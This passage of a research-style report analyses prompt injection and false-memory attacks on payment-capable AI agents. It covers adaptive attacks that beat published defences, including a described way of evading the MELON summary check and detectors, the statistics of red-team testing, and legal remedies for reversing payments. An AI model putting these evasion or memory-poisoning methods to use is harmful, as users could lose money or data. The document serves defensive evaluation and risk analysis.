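A low attack success rate may only show that the test used old attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks or prompt injection. Most of these defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. Attacks adapted to the defences succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

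An adaptive attacker tries out some text, scores how close each version came to working, and changes the most promising ones for the next round. Nasr and colleagues ran this loop with reinforcement learning, a search program that used a language model to rewrite attacks, and mathematical optimisation of the text. They also held a competition with more than 500 human participants.

The 12 defences worked in four ways:

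- **Instructions to the model.** Spotlighting marks which text the model should trust, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while the adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time against both.
- **Extra training.** MetaSecAlign had reported a 2% success rate on AgentDojo. The adaptive search raised it to 96%.
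- **Detectors.** The search beat ProtectAI's detector, Meta's PromptGuard and Google's Model Armor more than 90% of the time, and a fourth detector, PIGuard, 71% of the time. Many successful attacks looked like routine office policies, so a detector strict enough to catch them would also block a lot of harmless text.
- **Secret checks.** MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless request to summarise what it has read. If the agent takes the same actions again, the untrusted text probably caused them. Attackers who knew about this wrote text that took effect only outside a summary, and succeeded 95% of the time.

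Several of these methods resemble defences that researchers have tried against false memories, including the extra training tested on CrAIBench. However, nobody has shown that this training would fail in the same way.

The 90% figures are not estimates of everyday risk, because Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power and, in some tests, the detector's confidence score after each attempt. They wanted to know whether an attack existed, not how hard it would be to find. They still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attackers, who seem to have written most of the hostile pages found on the public web. The study did not include fixed-plan designs such as CaMeL.

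Anthropic now cites the study to explain why it uses adaptive tests, and the 2026 results suggest that newer models resist adaptive attackers much better than the 2025 defences did. Nasr and colleagues gained much of their success by using each defence's responses to improve the next attempt, which limits the comparison with the newer tests. In the coding test, the attacker had learned on earlier models and did not adapt to Opus 5 itself. For the browser test, Anthropic does not say whether the red-teamers revised their attacks against auto mode or only against the bare model.

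Tests that use only automated attackers may also miss weaknesses. In a subset of the 2025 tests, the automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, while the human participants together succeeded in all of them.

### What zero successes can prove

Suppose a developer runs n independent attacks and none succeeds. If the true success rate is p, the chance of this happening is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

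(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

If no attack succeeds in 300 trials, the 95% upper confidence limit on the success rate is about 1%. The developer can reasonably rule out a rate of 5%, but not one of 0.5%. Lowering the limit to 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials with no successes. Even that rate could matter for a popular product, because attacks on a million payments would allow about 100 thefts.

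Anthropic's browser test had 129 scenarios, so the limit is about 2.3% if each scenario counts as one trial. Counting all 1,290 attempts would give 0.23%, but ten attempts at one scenario provide less information than single attempts at ten different ones, as the results without safeguards show. About 48 attempts succeeded, all in 11 scenarios. If the successes had been spread at random, they would have affected about 40 scenarios. The agent was fairly safe in most situations and very unsafe in a few, where attacks worked more than 40% of the time.

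An older result shows the same pattern. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, a single strong attack on that model succeeded 4.7% of the time. If attempts had been independent, the chance of at least one success would have been 38% after ten attempts and 99% after 100. The measured figures were lower, at 33.6% and 63%, because in some scenarios every attempt failed. But a developer who happens to leave out the scenarios where attacks can succeed will see no failures, however many times it repeats the others.

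The assumption that attacks are independent fails more seriously when an attacker learns from earlier attempts. If only one hostile text in 10,000 works against a shopping agent, an attacker can open an account, run the same agent privately and try 30,000 different texts, with a 95% chance of finding at least one that works. The attacker then uses only that text against real users. Their risk depends on how often it works against their agents, which could be far more than 1 time in 10,000.

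Real attackers face difficulties that testers don't. Anthropic notes that they usually don't know exactly how the target has set up its agent, and that repeated attempts make detection more likely. A developer that notices the attack can also change the model or its safeguards. But attackers can avoid some of the risk of detection by practising in private. An attack through memory also gives the developer less time to react, because the hostile text may already be stored in the memory of users' agents when the developer first sees a theft.

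### A test for sensitive tasks

A developer that wants to show its agent can safely pay bills would need to test the whole path from hostile text to payment. CrAIBench began with the false memory already in the context, and eTAMP guaranteed retrieval, so neither measured that path. The overall risk for one planted text is a product of four conditional rates:

P(theft) = P(saved) × P(retrieved, if saved) × P(followed, if retrieved) × P(paid, if followed)

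When a test plants a false payee in an agent's memory, the results should show how often the memory search finds the entry and how often the model then uses it, as well as how often the whole attack succeeds. A low overall success rate might mean that the model recognises false payees, or only that the search rarely found this one. An attacker could get around a poor search by planting many copies.

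Testers should deliver the hostile text through routes attackers can use, such as emails, product pages and bank transfer references. The agent should then do weeks of ordinary work before the user asks for a payment. Testers can simulate most of the delay by moving the clock forward and adding harmless sessions, but some runs should last the full weeks, because developers update models and memory software in that time.

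The payment should go through a realistic checkout, with saved payees, login prompts and the bank's own confirmation screen, using accounts that the testers control. Software can then compare the recipient's account number and the amount with what the user wanted. The test also needs runs without an attack, partly to check that the safeguards still let genuine payments through. Anthropic reports its zero without saying how often auto mode blocked a legitimate action.

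Another reason for these runs is that agents can make wrong payments without an attacker's help. OpenAI tested its models on workplace tasks with ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions. A policy telling the model when to ask the user reduced the rate of unauthorised transactions from 6.8% to 4.3% for Astra and from 38.0% to 7.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI made the tasks deliberately difficult, so these rates would be lower in normal use, but they show that such a policy does not prevent every unauthorised payment.

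People outside the company should choose some of the scenarios and attack the finished product with its safeguards on. They should know exactly how those safeguards work, and Nasr and colleagues recommend giving human attackers this information. Developers already use some outside help. Gray Swan supplies the automated attacker for two of Anthropic's tests, and Anthropic has run public bug bounties, which pay people who find successful attacks. Anthropic was still setting up the bounty for Opus 5 when it published the model's results. For payments, the outsiders would also need scenarios that the developer cannot train on beforehand, as well as permission to publish failures.

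Neither AP2 nor the US banks' new terms require such a test before an agent can make payments. The guidance that two American banking associations requested from NIST in March 2026 would be voluntary. A bank or payment company that wants this evidence now would have to require it in its contract with the agent's developer.

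## How the cost of corrupted memory depends on the task and on whether it can be undone

An attack success rate that is tolerable for one task can be unacceptable for another. If a false memory makes an agent recommend the wrong kettle, the user can look at another shop. If it makes the agent send the electricity payment to a stranger, the user has to get the money back, and for some kinds of payment nobody is required to return it.

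The table compares six tasks. "D" marks what researchers demonstrated or found in use, and "I" marks an inference.

| Task | Likely route into memory | Time to detection | Means of reversal | Worst plausible loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptocurrency transfer | A stranger's chat message, as with ElizaOS (D) | Seconds, if the user checks the address in the agent's reply (I) | The recipient sends it back | Everything in the wallet (I) |
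| Bank transfer | A false account number in an email or invoice (I) | Weeks, when the real payee sends a reminder (I) | A request that the recipient's bank may refuse | The account balance, up to the transfer limit (I) |
| Card purchase | A product page from an earlier task, as in eTAMP (D, as far as opening a checkout address) | Days or weeks, when nothing arrives (I) | A dispute through the card company | The card's limit, before any refund (I) |
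| Change of password or recovery details | False browsing history, as in HistoryFixing (D for access to a code repository, I for passwords) | The next failed login (I) | The provider's recovery process | Every account that the lost one can reset (I) |
| Disclosure of identity or health data | A command saved in ChatGPT's memory, as in SpAIware (D for conversations, I for other records) | Possibly never (I) | None | Identity fraud, or permanent exposure of a diagnosis (I) |
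| Product research | A "Summarize with AI" link (D as an attempt on real users) | When the user checks another source (I) | A new search | A poor purchase (I) |

Every worst-loss entry is an inference. Product research is among the safer tasks only while a person makes the final choice. If the agent saves a mistaken conclusion and later buys from the shop it recommended, the mistake leads to a card purchase.

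### Reversing a payment and being reimbursed

Reversing a payment takes the money back from whoever received it. If the user is reimbursed instead, someone else, such as a bank or an insurer, covers the loss and the attacker keeps the money. The user may not care which happens, but reimbursement requires a third party that has agreed to pay or has a legal duty to.

**Credit cards** offer the best chance of reversal. The CFPB's *How can I get a refund on a product or service* advises cardholders to ask the seller first, then the card company, which can sometimes reverse the charge (a chargeback). According to the law firm Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), US rules let consumers dispute charges for goods that they did not accept or that did not arrive as agreed, and in practice the merchant bears the loss. That is the right result when the merchant is the fraudster, but if a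 false memory made the agent order the wrong shoes from an honest shop, the shop may pay for a fault in somebody else's software. Or the user could lose the dispute, because the shoes arrived as described.

For **US bank debits**, the remedy is mostly reimbursement. If a transfer was unauthorised, Regulation E limits the customer's share of the loss, whether or not the bank recovers the money. NAFCU's *CFPB Issues Regulation E FAQs* explains that a bank that needs more than ten business days to investigate must credit the account provisionally. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Error Resolution and Liability Limitations Under Regulations E and Z* adds that the bank can take the credit back if it finds no error. There is therefore a real risk that a user whose agent acted on a false memory might get the money back and then lose it again. Goodwin treats it as largely settled that customers who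 give an agent their login are generally responsible for its transfers, even unintended ones, though the firm does not discuss agents that an attacker has deceived.

**Instant payments** are final within seconds. On FedNow, the Federal Reserve's instant payment service, the payer's bank can ask for the money back under the *FedNow Service Operating Procedures* (2026). It should normally ask within 60 days, although that guideline doesn't apply to reports of fraud. The recipient's bank should answer by the end of the next business day, or within ten business days if it needs to investigate. It can agree, return part of the money or refuse. Recipients can withdraw the funds immediately, so the account may be empty by then.

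FedNow lets the recipient's bank accept a payment but delay posting it to the recipient's account while the bank carries out checks. The bank decides whether to do this, and the payer has no button to request it.

Customers can cancel **wires** for a short time. The New York State Senate's *Cancellation and Amendment of Payment Order* (2025), the text of a law that other states have in almost identical form, lets a customer cancel if the bank has a reasonable chance to act before it accepts the order. After that, the bank must agree or a rule of the payment system must allow it. Once the recipient's bank has accepted, cancellation also requires a particular reason, such as a mistake that sent money to someone not entitled to it, which seems to cover a payment to a false payee. Even then, the recipient's bank can recover the money only as far as the law on mistakes and restitution allows,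 and the customer may have to pay their own bank's legal costs for the attempt.

Commercial Division Blog's *Once Wire Transfer Request is Accepted, Funds Become Property of the Beneficiary* (2016) reports a New York ruling on a wire transfer that a bank sent by mistake. The court held that the money belonged to the recipient once the bank accepted the transfer, and that the recipient's creditors could pursue it.

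No bank can cancel a **blockchain transfer**, so the user has to rely on the recipient to return the money. Other payments can also become hard to recover. In the bank fraud the FBI describes in Security Boulevard's *FBI* (2025), criminals quickly wired stolen money to other accounts, often ones linked to cryptocurrency wallets, where it was hard to trace and recover.

### Data and account access

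*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for fully undoing an agent's action. Someone must have a complete record of the earlier state, the user must be able to restore that state without anyone else's help, and no outsider can have seen or acted on the changed state.

Disclosure of personal data can't be undone. If an agent sends a medical record to an unknown website, deleting the message or restoring a backup doesn't remove the recipient's copy. The user can make a leaked card number or password useless by changing it, but has no similar remedy for a leaked diagnosis.

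An account takeover is hard to undo because restoring the old settings requires access that the attacker now controls. The Federal Reserve Banks' *Account takeover fraud* notes that criminals may change the email address and phone number on an account, which makes it harder for the bank to warn the user. The user then loses the login, the alerts that would have revealed the theft and the usual way to dispute it.

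Such takeovers are already expensive without AI agents. The FBI's November 2025 alert, *Account Takeover Fraud via Impersonation of Financial Institution Support*, reports more than 5,100 complaints since January of that year about criminals impersonating banks and other financial institutions. Losses exceeded $262 million, or roughly $51,000 per complaint. According to Security Affairs' *FBI*, the bureau advises victims to ask their bank for a recall or reversal immediately, which is hard for someone who hasn't noticed the takeover and no longer receives alerts.

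If an agent's corrupted memory lists a stranger's recovery address as the user's own, the agent may put that address back after the user has regained the account.

### The risk over 50 tasks

Suppose corrupted memory causes a harmful action in 2% of sensitive tasks. The figure is only an illustration, since nobody has measured this rate in ordinary use. If the tasks are independent, the chance of at least one harmful action in 50 tasks is

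1 − 0.98^50 ≈ 0.64

or about 64%. On average, there will be one harmful action per 50 tasks.

But the tasks are not independent if the agent uses the same memory in all of them. If an agent has stored a false payee for a company, its user faces a high risk at every payment to that company, while a user with a clean memory faces none. The table shows three ways the average could still be 2%.

| How the 2% arises | Users with at least one harmful action in 50 tasks | Average harmful actions per affected user |
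|---|---|---|
| Every task carries a separate 2% risk | 64% | 1.6 |
| One user in 10 has a false memory that takes effect in 20% of tasks | 10% | 10 |
| One user in 50 has a false memory that takes effect every time | 2% | 50 |

For a given average, differences between users can only lower the share who suffer any harm, because 1 − (1 − q)^50 is a concave function of a user's own rate q. The 64% may therefore greatly overstate how many people lose money, and it does not show how much a few of them lose. The risk can also grow over time, because an agent may save a harmful action and later treat it as a precedent, as Yang and colleagues found.

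Detection is more useful when the bad payments come from a persistent false memory, because a user who finds and deletes the memory after the first payment could prevent the other 49. If the risks are separate, discovering one bad payment does nothing to prevent the next.

### Adding recovery, limits and delays

The financial cost also depends on how much the user can recover. Let n be the number of tasks, p the chance of a harmful payment in each, A the amount, and u the chance that the user never gets the money back from anyone. Then

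expected unrecovered loss = n × p × A × u

and, with independent tasks, the chance of at least one unrecovered payment is 1 − (1 − pu)^n.

The next table uses 50 payments of $500 and the same 2% rate. It assumes u is 10% for cards, 80% for instant payments and 100% for blockchain transfers. These are not measured recovery rates, and a real user's could be very different. The limit caps each false payment at $100. The delay holds every payment for a day, during which the user spots and cancels three-quarters of the false ones.

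| Payment and protection | Chance of at least one unrecovered payment | Expected unrecovered loss |
|---|---|---|
| Card, no added protection | 10% | $50 |
| Instant payment, no added protection | 55% | $400 |
| Blockchain transfer, no added protection | 64% | $500 |
| Instant payment, $100 limit | 55% | $80 |
| Instant payment, one-day delay | 18% | $100 |
| Instant payment, limit and delay | 18% | $20 |

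A limit on each payment makes individual losses smaller but no less likely. An attacker can still request smaller amounts more often, so the total paid to new recipients also needs a limit. A delay makes losses less likely only if someone is notified and checks the payment before it goes through.

The delay matters most when a false memory affects every payment. Without protection, 50 instant payments of $500 would have an expected unrecovered loss of $20,000. With the delay, if the user deletes the memory the first time they spot a false payment, the average number of false payments that go through before then is one third, and the expected loss is about $133. This estimate is optimistic, because someone who overlooks a wrong account number in June may well overlook it again in July.

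A developer can let some attacks through if users can undo the mistakes and repair the damage. But when a payment can't be reversed, an attacker may need only one success, perhaps on the largest payment of the year. Finding the false memory an hour later still protects future payments, but it may do nothing for a payment already made. The check therefore has to come between the agent's decision and the payment, and monitoring afterwards can't replace it.

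### Research on undo

Much of the research on undoing errors concerns the agent's own data. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) distinguishes correcting the information an agent uses from restoring what its actions changed. If an agent has sent an electricity payment to a false payee, deleting that payee corrects the information, but the electricity company still hasn't been paid.

*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agent memory, found that only 27 of 435 works offered any form of rollback, including those that only restore a stored fact. Even fewer tools can undo an outside effect, such as a payment.

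Several designs save a copy of data before the agent changes it. In *Parallax* (2026), the software takes a snapshot before it overwrites a file or writes to a database. Snapshots may not help with sent emails or calls to outside services, according to the paper, which recommends human approval for such irreversible actions. *L3M* (2026) accepts some irreversible actions, such as fetching a web page, if the agent's permission names the sites it may reach. A list of confirmed payees similarly limits where money can go, but it doesn't make payments reversible.

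Restoring a saved copy can also cause damage. In all eight of Waghmare and Sufi's tests, restoring a file erased the edits another person had made since it was saved. Similarly, restoring last month's copy of an agent's memory might remove a false payee, but it would also erase everything the user has told the agent since.

*NaSh* (2025) proposes that online services tell software how to undo each action and by when. If a booking involved several services, the agent would receive the earliest deadline. A bank could tell the agent that a transfer can be cancelled until five o'clock, and the agent could schedule its checks before then. The proposal depends on services building an undo function, and according to the paper, some actions will never have one.

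Reimbursement can cover part of the loss. *Quantifying Trust* (2026) introduces the Agentic Risk Standard, in which an underwriter charges a premium and repays the user if the agent fails. The agent's provider may also have to put up collateral before handling the user's money. Lichtenberg (2026), in *What do you do when your AI agent hallucinates with your money?*, reports that the researchers expect pricing the risk to be the main difficulty.

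In a simplified simulation, underwriting reduced users' losses but traded off against the underwriter's solvency and merchants' convenience. Corrupted memory would make underwriting harder to price, because one popular hostile page could corrupt thousands of agents' memories and lead to thousands of claims in the same week. A payout also cannot make a disclosed medical record private again.

### Does this leave the agent useful?

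To limit damage in ElizaOS, Patlan and colleagues considered the most thorough option, a wallet plugin that can check balances and receive money but not send it. They point out that people who want automated trading would find such an agent impractical. Similarly, Goodwin says that asking the user of a shopping agent to review the terms before every purchase would reduce the risk but make the product less attractive.

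Waghmare and Sufi's work gives some idea of the cost. They sort actions into five classes and suggest a different rule for each:

- An agent may read public information freely.
- It may make a fully restorable change and then notify the user.
- If a further action can put things right at a known cost, it may act within a budget the user has approved.
- It must ask before each action that is hard to recover from, including changes to passwords and access.
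- It must never take an irreversible action on its own.

They then replayed recorded agent runs to see where such rules would have stopped for approval. The recordings included 29 attacks that they could link to a specific action and 770 ordinary runs in which the agent had succeeded. Their full system would have asked before all 29 attacks, but only 119 of the ordinary runs (15%) would have finished without a prompt. A rule that asked only before high-severity actions would have left 312 ordinary runs (41%) uninterrupted, but it would have asked before only 9 of the attacks.

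The replay makes the objection look serious, though it could overstate or understate the problem. All the runs came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an old model, and the test allowed no pre-approved budgets, which would have removed some of the prompts to the user. But a prompt stops an attack only if the user refuses it, and a replay can't show how often users would.

The harm a delay does depends on the payment. An electricity bill is usually due in a week or more, so holding the payment for a day does the user no harm, and only payments to new account numbers need to be held. The Federal Reserve Banks' *Fraud and instant payments* recommends a similar pause for businesses, in which a second person approves certain payments. A concert ticket may sell out during a one-day hold, but if the agent buys it immediately, paying by card and setting a low limit would contain most of the damage from corrupted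 memory.

Delaying transfers or requiring approval for them is impractical for an agent that trades cryptocurrency all day, and nobody can reverse the transfers. The user can still keep most of their money in a wallet the agent cannot reach, and treat the balance in the agent's wallet as money they could lose all at once.
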